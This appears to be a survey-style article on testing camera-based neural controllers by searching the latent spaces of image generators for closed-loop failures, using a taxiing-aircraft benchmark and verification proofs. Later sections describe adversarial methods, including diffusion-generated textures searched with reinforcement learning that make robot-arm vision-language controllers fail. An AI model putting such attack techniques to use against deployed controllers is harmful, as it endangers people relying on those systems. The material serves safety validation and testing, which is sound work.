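# Failure search in generative latent spaces for camera-based neural controllers

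## The control loop, the camera and the image generator

A camera-based controller is a neural network that turns camera images into control actions such as steering or braking. Engineers have built such controllers for cars, drones, indoor robots and taxiing aircraft. They are hard to test because nobody can list in advance the images a camera will deliver, and because a wrong action takes the vehicle somewhere it should not be, which changes the next image and therefore the next action.

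Failure search in generative latent spaces is a family of test methods for these systems. It uses an image generator, a learned model that turns a vector of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. The tester searches the latent space, which contains all possible codes, for codes whose pictures make the vehicle crash, leave the road or break some other requirement. Researchers disagree about what role the generator should play. Some use it to replace the camera, some only to edit images from a camera or simulator, and some to generate the whole scene as video.

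### The closed loop

Two lines describe the system under test:

next state = f(state, controller(image))

image = g(state, z)

The state is a short list of numbers that gives the vehicle's position and motion. The function f is the dynamics, which computes the state one time step later from the current state and the controller's action. The function g represents the camera and the scene in front of it. Its image depends on the state, because a vehicle near the kerb has a different view from one in mid-lane, and on z, which covers everything else that affects the image, such as the time of day, cloud cover or worn road markings. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write the same loop as D(x, C(P(x, e))), where D is the dynamics, C the controller, P the camera and e the environment.

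Engineers can usually write down f, and they have the controller as a file, but they have no formula for the camera g. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore replaces the true camera with a generative model that takes the same state, plus a latent code z in place of the weather and light. A starting state and one z for each time step then determine the entire run, including the images, so the tester can search over starting states and latent codes.

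A closed-loop failure is a run that breaks a safety or task requirement, not a wrong output on one image.

### The taxiing problem

One small example recurs throughout this literature. A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis down runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with a camera on its right wing. Its state has two parts, the crosstrack position p (the distance in metres from the centreline) and the heading error θ (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline). The runway's edges lie at p = −10 and p = +10. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the motion as

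p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

where v is the taxi speed of 5 m/s, L is the 5 m between front and back wheels, Δt is the time step and φ is the steering angle. A neural network estimates p and θ from the image, and a fixed steering law turns the two estimates into an angle:

φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

Cai and colleagues simulate the motion in steps of 0.05 s and update the steering angle once a second. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) takes the limit as the time step goes to zero, so p changes at the rate v sin θ and θ at the rate (v/L) tan φ.

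The constants in the steering law make sense only with angles in degrees. In radians, which Akinwande and colleagues list as the unit of heading error, an aircraft 10 m off centre would get a steering angle of more than a full turn. In degrees, an aircraft 5 m off centre and pointing straight ahead gets a gentle steering angle of −3.7° and begins to turn back at about 3.7° a second. The turn would stop at a heading of about −8.4°, where the law's two terms cancel and the aircraft closes on the centreline at roughly 0.7 m/s.

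The same arithmetic shows that a wrong output need not cause a failure. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and the network misjudges its position by 5 m on a single image. The steering is off by 3.7° for one second, and the aircraft strays a little over half a metre before correct estimates bring it back. If the network makes the same error on every image, the aircraft settles on a line 5 m from the centre. A constant error of 10 m puts it at the runway's edge.

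*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) used simulation to compare the states where the network's error exceeded a threshold with the states from which the aircraft left the runway. The aircraft taxied safely from some states with large errors and ran off the runway from some with small errors. Changing the threshold did not remove the mismatch. A tester who searches only for large errors on single images will therefore raise false alarms and miss real failures.

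Taxiing is a toy problem, with two state variables, one runway and a tiny image. It has lasted because a method that cannot handle a problem this small will not handle a car in traffic. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes a benchmark built on it.

### Searching for a run that fails

For the taxiing aircraft, the safety requirement is that p stay between −10 and +10 for the whole run. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification as finding a sequence of disturbances that makes a run violate such a requirement. Disturbances are whatever the tester may vary. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as examples. In the loop above, the disturbances are the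 values of z.

Random sampling rarely finds a failure in a system that mostly works, so the tester needs a score that measures how close each run came to failing. In the taxiing case, a natural score is the smallest value of 10 − |p| during the run, which an optimiser can minimise. The score shrinks as the aircraft nears the edge and turns negative when the aircraft crosses it. A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. Proving that no z in a given set causes a failure requires formal verification, which takes far more computation.

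Falsification has an awkward feature, which is that it often succeeds too easily. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that collision, and an engineer learns little from it. Adaptive stress testing is their answer. It looks for the likeliest run that fails, given a probability model of the disturbances. If the disturbances are independent from one step to the next, the problem is to

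maximise P(z₀) × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T), subject to the run ending in failure.

Lee and colleagues solve this problem with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which an algorithm picks one disturbance per time step and is rewarded for likely disturbances and failed runs. They used it to find probable near-collisions for prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The quality of the answer depends on the quality of P. An engineer can estimate P for wind or sensor error from records, but it is much less obvious what P should be for images.

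### Why pixels are a poor place to search

The most direct way to vary an image is to change its pixels. The wing camera's colour picture has 200 × 360 pixels with three colour values each, or 216,000 numbers. Before the picture reaches the taxiing controller, a fixed procedure crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to grey and shrinks it to 8 × 16 pixels, which still leaves 128 dimensions. Katz and colleagues could divide each dimension of the two-dimensional state space into 128 bins and check all 16,384 cells. Dividing each of the 128 pixels into just two levels, dark and bright, would give 2¹²⁸ cells, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

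Nearly all of those cells contain only visual noise. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) points out that most arrays of pixel values are not images that any camera would record. To restrict the search to plausible images, the tester would have to define what a runway looks like in terms of pixel values, and nobody knows how to do that.

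One way round the difficulty is to stay very close to images that are certainly real. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) did this in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, for an early version of the taxiing problem with a different steering law. The simulator rendered an image once a second, and the search could shift each pixel by up to a small amount δ, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Because searching over all 128 pixel shifts was impractical, they used Marabou, a program that checks properties of neural networks, to compute the noise pattern within that limit that pushed the steering furthest to one side. This left the search with one number per step, which set the strength and direction of the push. They assigned likelihoods from a bell curve centred on zero, so weak noise counted as more likely than strong noise.

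With δ capped at 0.027, the search found no failure. At 0.028, under three per cent of the brightness range, it drove the aircraft off the side in 26 steps, and at 0.04 it did so in 11. At 0.035, a constant push to one side was too weak, but the search found a less obvious sequence that turned the aircraft right, then sharply left and over the edge. When Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou's patterns with the best of 5,000 random ones at each step, the aircraft never got more than 5 m from the centreline, because random noise in 128 dimensions mostly cancels out.

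The failures also suggested a cause. The aircraft left the runway when it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, and runs that crossed elsewhere stayed on. The likelihoods deserve less trust because they depend only on how strong the noise is and how many steps it lasts, so the 11-step failure at 0.04 came out as more likely than the 26-step failure at 0.028. They don't account for whether any camera would ever produce the particular patterns that Marabou computed.

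Small independent pixel shifts also don't reproduce most of the variation on a real runway. A skid mark darkens a few neighbouring pixels by far more than 0.035. A low sun changes the whole image in a way that depends on the aircraft's heading. Julian and colleagues left skid marks and reflective puddles to future work, and Katz and colleagues name lighting and skid marks as the variations that noise does not reproduce.

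Runway markings and lighting can cause failures. Chakraborty and Bansal ran the taxiing controller on full-colour simulator images and found a starting state from which the network mistook a painted strip at the runway's side for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When they covered the strip with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied normally. At night the strip was too dark to mislead the network, so the same start was safe, but further along the runway the darkness hid the centreline and the aircraft ran off there. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find the painted-strip failure once.

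### From a latent code to an image

A simulator can render a painted strip or a night scene if somebody has modelled it, whereas a learned generator gets its variation from a collection of images. Three designs of learned generator dominate, and in all of them the tester can treat the trained generator as a function from numbers to images.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a latent code z, drawn at random from a simple distribution called the latent prior, into an image. The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Training adjusts D to distinguish training images from generated ones, and adjusts G to make that harder by minimising the average of log(1 − D(G(z))). After training, the engineer keeps only G. It makes an image in one quick pass, which suits a search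 that needs thousands of them, but a GAN offers no direct way to find the code that would reproduce a given photograph.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, can turn an image into a code as well as a code into an image. Its encoder maps an image to a mean and a spread for each entry of the code. The program draws a code from the resulting distribution, and the decoder produces an approximation of the original image from it. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty that grows as the encoder's distributions move away from a standard normal distribution. Because of the penalty, a new code drawn from the standard normal will usually decode to a sensible image. VAE images tend to be blurry because, when a code could match two sharp images, the decoder lowers its error by producing their average.

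A diffusion model makes images by gradually removing noise. During training, the program mixes each image x with random noise ε, roughly as √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, where a ranges from near 1 (almost all image) to near 0 (almost all noise). A network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, over some tens or hundreds of steps. Some versions add fresh noise along the way. In those that do not, the initial noise determines the image and serves as the latent code. This code has as many entries as the image, or as a compressed version of the image if the model works on one. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model of the second kind, makes a 512 × 512 picture from 16,384 numbers, over a hundred times as many as the taxiing controller's whole input. Almost any draw of noise leads to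 a believable picture, whereas randomly drawn pixels almost always look like static, so a tester gains realism from a diffusion model rather than a smaller code.

To close the loop, the generator must produce the view from the aircraft's current position. A plain generator trained on runway pictures shows a runway from an arbitrary position. A conditional generator takes the state as a second input, which gives the g(state, z) of the loop equation, and learns from images labelled with their state. In a conditional GAN, the discriminator also receives the label, so a realistic picture from the wrong position counts as a fake. Cai and colleagues describe the state as guiding what the picture shows, while the latent code captures unlabelled features of the environment. This separation is learned and can be imperfect. If changing z also shifts the apparent position of the centreline, the controller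 may steer correctly for the picture but wrongly for the label, and the search will report a failure caused by the generator. The entries of a GAN's latent code also have no direct physical meaning, as Akinwande and colleagues note, so a range of codes doesn't correspond to a definite range of weather or light.

Conditioning on text works in much the same way. A language network turns a caption into vectors, and the image model, which was trained on captioned pictures, receives them at every denoising step. The caption determines the kind of scene, such as a wet runway at dusk, while z determines which scene of that kind is generated. Words are too imprecise to place an aircraft 3.5 m left of a centreline, so testers who use text usually add a stronger condition, such as an existing image or, in a video world model, the preceding frames and the controller's actions.

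## How latent codes are searched for closed-loop failures

Once a generator replaces the camera, failure search becomes an optimisation problem. The tester looks for latent codes that minimise the safety margin of a run while keeping the images plausible.

### The search objective

For the taxiing aircraft, the margin m is the score already described, the smallest value of 10 − |p| during the run. It depends on the starting state s₀ and on the code z_t at each step t, so the search problem is to

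minimise m(s₀, z₀, …, z_T), with every z_t in a set Z of plausible codes.

*Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025) uses the same kind of score for other vehicles. If a drone must stay more than 1.5 m from every obstacle, its margin is its smallest distance to any obstacle minus 1.5 m. If a vehicle has several requirements, its score is the smallest of their margins.

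Testers define Z, the set of latent codes to search, in different ways. Katz and colleagues' taxiing generator takes a code of two numbers, each between −1 and 1. They narrowed the range to ±0.8 after finding that codes near the edge often produced flawed images. Other testers penalise codes that are improbable under the latent prior, though researchers disagree about whether the failures found this way are any more likely to occur in operation.

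Minimising m returns the worst run the search can find, which may be a freak. Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failing run instead. A tester who wants to know all the ways a system fails needs a sample of failing runs, drawn in proportion to how often they would come up by chance:

p(z | failure) ∝ p(z) if m ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

where z stands for all the codes of the run.

### One code for the run or a new code at each step

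The tester must also decide whether the code may change during the run. In the taxiing problem, a 30-second run with one steering update per second has 2 latent values to search if the code stays fixed and 60 if it can change at every update. With a diffusion model that uses 16,384 noise values per image, a 280-step run would have about 4.6 million if the code changed at every step, which is a strong practical reason to keep one code for the whole run.

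The choice also changes which failures exist. Suppose the images make the controller misjudge p by a constant b, so that it steers by

φ = −0.74 (p + b) − 0.44 θ

The aircraft stops drifting sideways when θ = 0 and stops turning when φ = 0. Both hold only at p = −b, so a constant error of 10 m puts the aircraft at the runway's edge. If the network also misjudges θ by a constant c degrees, the aircraft settles a further 0.44c/0.74 metres off, or about 6 m for a 10° error.

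A lasting error of exactly 10 m takes more than 20 seconds to bring the aircraft to the runway's edge, and a lasting error of 15 m takes it over the edge in about 7.5 seconds. The controller soon recovers from an error on a single image. A lasting error is strange, because the network must estimate that an aircraft at the runway's edge is on the centreline. However, the painted-strip failure that Chakraborty and Bansal found suggests that this can happen.

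Suppose that codes drawn at random from the latent prior cause normally distributed errors in p with a standard deviation of 5 m. If the tester keeps the same code for a whole run, the error exceeds 10 m in about one run in twenty, and the aircraft leaves the runway. If the tester draws a new code every second, the errors mostly cancel, and the aircraft's position has a standard deviation of about 1.4 m. The runway edge is then seven standard deviations away, so random testing will practically never find a failure.

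For an optimiser, the order is reversed. The worst run with changing codes is at least as bad as the worst run with a fixed code, because the optimiser can pick the most harmful code for each new position or use the same code every time.

Whether it is more realistic to hold the latent code fixed for a whole run or let it change at every step depends on what the code represents. Low sun or a wet surface lasts for the whole run, whereas a skid mark is in view for only a few images. In Katz and colleagues' generator, the code mainly captures the aircraft's progress along the runway, which determines how much of a centreline dash is visible and changes with every image. Akinwande and colleagues held the light and other conditions fixed within each run when they recorded training images, but their safety analysis lets those conditions change at every step. This is the right choice for a proof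 because it covers both steady and changing conditions. A failure search that allows the same changes, however, can return a run in which the light jumps from one image to the next. A tester can rule out such runs by limiting how far the code may move per step.

Other systems also tend to fail by drifting. *BadWAM* (2026), a study of attacks on robot controllers called world-action models, found that failed runs accumulated much larger shifts in the robot's actions than successful ones. In its example, the robot began with a sensible plan and gradually moved away from its task. One taxiing failure that Julian and colleagues found built up over 46 one-second steps.

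### From simulator settings to image codes

Early work of this kind searched the settings of a simulator. *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020; first circulated in 2018) tested a driving network in the CARLA simulator by varying the weather and the camera's height and pitch. It ran the network under 1,000 random combinations of these settings, kept the 100 with the worst scores and trained a GAN on them. The GAN turns a latent code into settings, and the simulator renders the images. Under random settings, the network failed 8% of the time at driving straight, 18% at taking one turn and 48% at navigating between two points. Under the GAN's settings, it failed 98 to 100% of the time on all three tasks.

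Hamdi and colleagues also fitted a simpler regression model to the 1,000 scores. It did as well as the GAN, and the settings it picked caused a failure every time. A GAN has little to add when there are only three settings to vary. It did better on drone racing tracks described by five control points, where the drone failed on 86% of the GAN's tracks, compared with 44% of the regression model's and 16% of random tracks. The driving network was very sensitive to small changes in the camera's position and least sensitive to the weather.

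In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) moved the search into the latent space of an image generator. They trained a VAE on handwritten digits and searched its codes by hill climbing. This method adds a random amount to one entry of the code, decodes the image, keeps the change if the score improves, and moves on to the next entry. When they ran the same procedure directly on pixels, it reached the same score but produced static, while the latent search produced something like a digit. The code had 400 entries and the image 784 pixels, so the gain came far more from realism than from a smaller search space.

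Kang and colleagues then searched near the code of a real test image for codes whose generated images the classifier would label differently. One resulting image could be a 4 or a 9, and a person could not tell which. Such an image shows where the classifier's decision boundary lies, but it is hard to call either label a mistake. They also tested only single images. The following year, Katz and colleagues put an image generator inside a control loop to prove the taxiing controller safe, and noted that the same setup could be used to search for failing runs.

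### Random sampling and best-of-N

The simplest search draws codes from the latent prior, runs the system with each and keeps the run with the smallest margin. It needs no access to the internals of the controller or generator, and the runs can be done in parallel. It also gives an unbiased estimate of how often the system fails on the generator's images, which more sophisticated methods do not give directly.

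Random sampling needs many runs to find rare failures. If a fraction f of runs fail, the tester needs about 3/f runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated a car at a junction with one other car approaching. In their hardest case, 707 million random runs produced 1,028 collisions. The full set of random simulations took three weeks on a computer cluster.

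The largest error found in N random runs grows only slowly with N. If errors follow a bell curve, the largest of 100 draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. Random sampling is still the sensible place to start. In Akinwande and colleagues' experiments, uniform sampling of starting states and latent codes found most of the failing runs with a small fraction of the computation needed for a proof.

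### The cross-entropy method and sampling many failures

The cross-entropy method uses each batch of runs to improve the next:

1. Draw a batch of codes from a bell curve with a given mean and spread.
2. Run the system with each code and record the margin.
3. Keep the codes with the smallest margins, say the best tenth.
4. Move the mean and spread towards those of the kept codes, and repeat.

Like random sampling, this method needs only the margins. But a single bell curve can describe only one cluster of failures well, and the number of values needed to specify its shape grows quickly with the length of the code. For a code of 16,384 entries, describing how the entries vary together takes 134 million numbers, so in practice testers fit each entry separately and lose the correlations between them.

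Wang and colleagues measured how much a Gaussian distribution hinders the search. Their test car measures the other car's relative position and velocity (four numbers) 23 times in a run, so each run depends on 92 measurement errors. The experiment uses no images, but the errors are Gaussian, like most latent priors, so the comparison also applies to a search with a new latent code at each step.

One method replaces the bell curve with a diffusion model that generates whole sequences of errors. The training loop resembles the cross-entropy method. The model proposes sequences, the simulator scores them, and the model trains on the 10% that came closest to a collision. The cut-off falls each round until it reaches actual collisions or stops improving. The model also receives the cars' starting positions and velocities, so the tester can use it to search for failures from any start.

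| Other car comes from | Failures, random errors | Failures, cross-entropy method | Failures, diffusion model | Variety, cross-entropy method | Variety, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 0% | 21.3% | none found | 0.80 |
| North | 0.0757% | 1.30% | 0.48% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| West | 0.00217% | 0.69% | 0.94% | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| East | 0.00925% | 1.38% | 1.60% | 0.38 | 0.78 |

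The variety columns show, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the range of collisions from random simulation each method reproduced. The diffusion model reproduced more of the range in every case. When the other car came from the south, the collisions had no common pattern that a bell curve could fit, and the cross-entropy method found no collisions. When the other car came from the north, the cross-entropy method produced collisions more often than the diffusion model but reproduced only about half the range. An engineer might therefore prefer it in the north case to find one collision to debug, but not to list the types of failure.

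In three of the four cases, fewer than 2% of the diffusion model's samples caused a collision, and in the north case its collision rate was only about six times the rate for random errors. Training took 16 to 90 hours per case on one graphics card, compared with about 32 hours for the cross-entropy method. Wang and colleagues set the measurement noise high enough to produce a usable number of collisions, so these rates do not predict how often a real car would collide.

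### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of codes and runs the system with each one. It picks parents, favoring codes with small margins, then mixes the entries of two parents to make a child, adds small random changes and runs the system with the child. The best of the parents and children form the next generation. The method needs only margins and can handle scores that change abruptly. The population can fill up with near-copies of one failure, so Humeniuk and Khomh delete codes that are too similar.

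Their method, RILaST, searches a learned latent space of test descriptions rather than images. In the drone problem, 19 numbers describe up to three boxes in the drone's path, and in the lane-keeping problem, 17 numbers describe the bends of a road. A VAE turns each description into a code of the same length, and the evolutionary search works on the codes. Neither problem varies the light or weather, and the lane-keeping system knows the road's shape in advance, so RILaST does not test how a controller responds to unfamiliar images.

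RILaST's search of the latent space found 3 to 4.5 times more diverse failures than searches of the original descriptions. Each drone simulation took four to five minutes, so the budget of 200 runs took 13 to 17 hours. TUMB, a rival drone-testing tool, found a third more failures than RILaST, but RILaST's failures were 2.35 times as diverse by Humeniuk and Khomh's measure.

Much of the gain came from the VAE's training data. Humeniuk and Khomh trained it on 10,000 tests from an earlier evolutionary search, which had optimized them for difficulty using measures that are quick to compute without the simulator, such as the sharpest bend in the road. With this VAE, the best latent search found 3.6 times as many failures as the best ordinary search for the drone and 4.1 times as many for the car. When they trained a VAE on random tests instead, the latent search had no clear advantage for the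 drone and found 71% more failures for the car.

Image generators are usually trained on ordinary camera images, which makes them more like the VAE trained on random tests. They will probably keep the pictures realistic, but may not make failures three or four times easier to find.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is useful when each run takes a lot of computation, because it uses earlier results to choose the next latent code. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the margins measured so far. The model predicts the margin for each untried code and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The program tests the code with the largest expected improvement, adds the result to the model and repeats.

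Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process can find a failure in few runs if the latent code has only a handful of entries. In high dimensions, nearly every code is far from all the earlier ones, so the model gives little information about its outcome. The runs also have to be done one after another, and the time needed to fit the model exactly grows with the cube of the number of runs.

Hamdi and colleagues used 10,000 steps of Bayesian optimisation to find views that make an object detector fail, varying eight settings for the camera, the light and the object. On average, the detector failed on 56% of the resulting views, compared with 46% of random views and 75% of views from their basic GAN. They left Bayesian optimisation out of the driving and drone tests because it would have taken too long. Each driving result took 15 minutes, so 10,000 in sequence would have taken 104 days.

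### Gradients through the generator and controller

All the methods so far learn one number from each run. If the tester has the weights of both networks, calculus provides much more. For a code held through a taxiing run, the useful quantity is the error b, and the chain rule gives its slope:

∂b/∂z = (∂ estimate of p / ∂ image) × (∂ image / ∂z)

The program computes the gradient of the error with respect to the latent code, moves the code a small distance in the direction that increases the error, returns it to Z if the step took it outside, and repeats. One backward pass gives the gradient for every entry of the code. Estimating it by changing one entry at a time would take 16,384 extra runs for a typical diffusion model. StressDream, a search method for video world models, uses gradients of this kind.

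To compute the gradient of the margin over a complete run, the tester must also differentiate the dynamics, which many simulators do not allow. Over a long run, the gradients can vanish or explode. A diffusion model adds tens of denoising steps per image, which the computer must store or recompute. Because the margin depends only on the worst moment of the run, its gradient contains no direct information about a second near-miss. Gradient search is also local, so it may stop at a code that no small change can improve, even if a failure exists elsewhere in the latent space.

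### Training a network to propose codes

Julian and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a search policy for disturbances that change at every step. At each step that does not end the run, the policy receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, a negative number that is closer to zero for likelier disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, the policy receives a large penalty that grows with the distance from failure. Because this penalty outweighs the step rewards, the policy first learns to cause failures, then to cause them with likelier disturbances.

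Researchers have tried two learning methods to search for failures, tree search and deep Q-learning. Tree search builds a branching record of disturbances from one starting state, extends the promising branches and estimates the value of each new branch with a run of random disturbances. Deep Q-learning trains a network to predict the value of every disturbance in every state, so what it learns in one state can help in another. Both methods need many runs and struggle if failures are so rare that the early runs provide no guidance.

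*DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to search the noise input of a diffusion model for a single texture, such as a tablecloth pattern, that stays in view for the whole run and makes a robot fail its task. Stable Diffusion 2.1, with fixed weights, generates the texture from 16,384 noise values. The program rescales each noise vector to a length of 128, the usual length of a random vector of that size. Xia, Wang and colleagues tested the method on two robot-arm controllers, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

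A proposal network learns which noise to try. It takes a text prompt and offers candidates from eight separate output branches, each of which works with 128 numbers and expands them to the full 16,384. Training has two phases:

1. The network learns to reproduce noise vectors that did well in an earlier search.
2. In each further round it proposes three new vectors, and the program sometimes adds a variation on an old success or a random vector. The diffusion model turns them into textures, the simulator runs the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, updates the network.

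Early in training, the reward depends only on how much the texture changes which parts of the image the controller attends to. Later it also includes task failures, and finally changes in the arm's movements. The early reward guides the search before any texture causes a failure. To compute it, the tester needs access to the controller's attention, but not its gradients.

Xia and colleagues chose each texture on one set of starting positions and tested it on others. Of the runs that succeeded with a plain coloured patch, 57.9% failed with the searched texture, compared with 19.7% with random natural textures. The failure rate with searched textures ranged from 20.7% for π0.5 on one group of tasks to 100% for OpenVLA-OFT on another. In these tests the texture always filled the same upper-left region of the image, so it did not shift with perspective as a real tablecloth would.

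Much of the 19.7% is probably due to the robots' ordinary unreliability. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 18 of 30 runs with the plain patch. With a random natural texture, 6 of those 18 runs failed, but 8 of the 12 that had failed succeeded. Overall success rates avoid this problem because they count changes in both directions. Averaged over all the groups, success was 84% with the plain patch, 79% with random natural textures and 40% with searched ones. On balance, random textures did little harm, and the search made a large difference.

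It is less clear how much the proposal network contributes. Two evolutionary searches of the same diffusion model reached failure rates of 31.7% and 33.8% after 30 rounds, while the proposal network reached 51.2% after three. But the network started from the results of an earlier search, whose 200 runs are not included in the round count. In a separate test on π0.5, the failure rate without this head start rose from 0% after three rounds to 29.6% after 24. With it, the rate rose from 33.3% to 37.0%. The head start therefore accounts for the fast beginning, but most of its advantage had gone by round 24.

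The textures also caused failures on tasks not used to choose them. For π0.5, textures chosen on one group of tasks caused failures in 37.5% of otherwise successful runs on the other groups, about the same as the 35.7% on their own group. The textures evidently disturb the controller in general, so a tester could search on short tasks that take little compute and then try the same textures on long ones.

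## The case for letting the generator stand in for the camera

No tester can try every setting of a diffusion model's 16,384 noise values. Katz and colleagues made thorough testing possible by keeping the generator tiny. They trained a conditional generator to draw the runway from any given state, then connected its output directly to the input of the taxiing controller. With the steering law added, this gives a single function:

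(p, θ, z₁, z₂) → steering angle

The controller still receives 128 pixels, but the tester no longer has to search them, because the generator's four inputs determine what the controller does on any picture this generator can make. Testing every combination of 100 values for each input takes 100 million evaluations of a network with a few hundred thousand weights, which a modern graphics card can do in a few minutes.

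Every failure then comes with the exact state and code that caused it, so an engineer can replay it and see how far the failure extends around that point. If the search finds no failures, a verifier can try to prove that no failing code exists. Search results and proofs can also be checked against each other. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, if one tool reports a proof and another a violation, the second has to supply an input that violates the requirement, and the organisers rerun the network on it.

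Replacing the camera also makes the question more precise because, as Cai and colleagues point out, the set of all pictures that a particular generator makes of a car five metres ahead is well defined, unlike the set of all photographs of one. The result carries over to the real camera if every real image lies within a known small distance of some generated one, which *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes. The generator can be a VAE instead of a GAN, as in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which uses one with an eight-number code for a driving controller.

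### The taxiing proof

Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 X-Plane images along a single 200-metre stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 m to either side of the centreline and turned up to 30° either way.

Their first generator was a convolutional GAN, which makes good images but which most verifiers of the time could not handle. They needed a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, and tried two ways of training it. The first was to train it against the convolutional GAN's discriminator, but the network then drew the runway only as it looks between two centreline dashes. This is mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image that the discriminator accepts as real and leaves out the rest of the data.

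The second way was distillation, which means training the small network to copy the large one. Given random states and codes, the small network learned to reproduce the large generator's picture pixel by pixel, with a small bonus for pictures that the discriminator accepted. This avoided the collapse because every code had a particular picture to match. The controller's estimates of position and heading scattered about as much on the small network's pictures as on the simulator's, and simulated runs from nine starting positions looked much the same with either set of pictures.

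The proof divides the state space into 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by just under half a degree. For each cell, a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could produce, over every state in the cell and every allowed code. Applying the equations of motion to these two angles gives a box that must contain the next state, and every cell the box touches counts as reachable. A starting cell is safe if no chain of reachable cells leads from it off the runway.

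The proof shows that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from any starting position there, as long as the initial heading error is reasonably small. The cells it leaves unproven lie near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where there is probably no time to turn. When the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading within 10° of straight, the set of reachable states shrinks and, after 16 seconds, settles into a small region around the centreline.

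This holds for one stretch of runway, without changes in weather or time of day, which Katz and colleagues left to future work. It doesn't conflict with the failures that Chakraborty and Bansal found at night and beside a painted strip.

### Measuring what the generator covers

A proof over generated images says little about the aircraft if the generator leaves out much of what the camera sees. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how closely their generator could match each of the 10,000 training images. For image xᵢ with state sᵢ, they computed

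dᵢ = the minimum over z of ‖xᵢ − G(sᵢ, z)‖

where the double bars stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Recall at a distance r is the share of training images with dᵢ no larger than r. Because the generator is so small, a verifier can find the true minimum, where an ordinary search might miss it.

The measure detected the collapse. The collapsed generator's distances were larger and more spread out, and its worst match was missing long sections of the dashed centreline. The copied generator's worst match had an edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

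However, pixel distance is a crude guide to what a controller will do. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1, and so does shifting all 128 pixels by 0.088. Julian and colleagues drove the aircraft off the runway with pixel shifts of 0.028, which give a distance of at most 0.32. So a real image could count as well covered even if the controller would steer quite differently on it than on its nearest generated neighbour. Katz and colleagues mainly used recall to compare generators, which is safer than using it as a threshold for accepting one.

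It is also limited to the training images, so if they include no wet runways, it does not penalize a generator for being unable to produce one.

Recall also does not measure the opposite fault, which is generating images that no camera would take. In a proof, such images only make the result harder to reach. In a failure search, an optimiser will steer towards them if they make the controller fail, so a generator that is good enough for a proof can be poor for a search.

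To avoid such pictures, Katz and colleagues cut the latent square to ±0.8. This keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its area, and also 64% of its probability, because they drew the codes uniformly. They found that recall barely fell. The same cut would remove a larger share of a longer code's range, keeping 41% for a four-number code and 11% for a ten-number code.

### Tightening the proof

The cell method always errs toward caution, and its errors accumulate until harmless runs look dangerous. Cai and colleagues traced this excess caution to two sources.

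One problem is that the cell method doesn't preserve which steering angle goes with which state. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and a cell covers headings from 5.0° to 5.47°. With perfect estimates, the steering law turns the aircraft back by 2.2° over the next second at the low end of the cell and by 2.41° at the high end. The headings a second later run from 2.8° to 3.06°, so the range has narrowed. The cell method combines the largest heading with the weakest correction and the smallest heading with the strongest, and gets a range of 2.59° to 3.27°, which is wider than the original cell even though the controller is straightening the aircraft.

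To avoid this, Cai and colleagues attached the equations of motion to the network, a step they call composition, so that the analysis keeps each state together with its own steering angle. Their first attempt failed because the verifier α,β-CROWN starts from rough bounds, which allowed steering angles up to 90°, where the tangent is infinite. They switched to an exact method for this simple type of network. The method records how each next state depends on the starting state.

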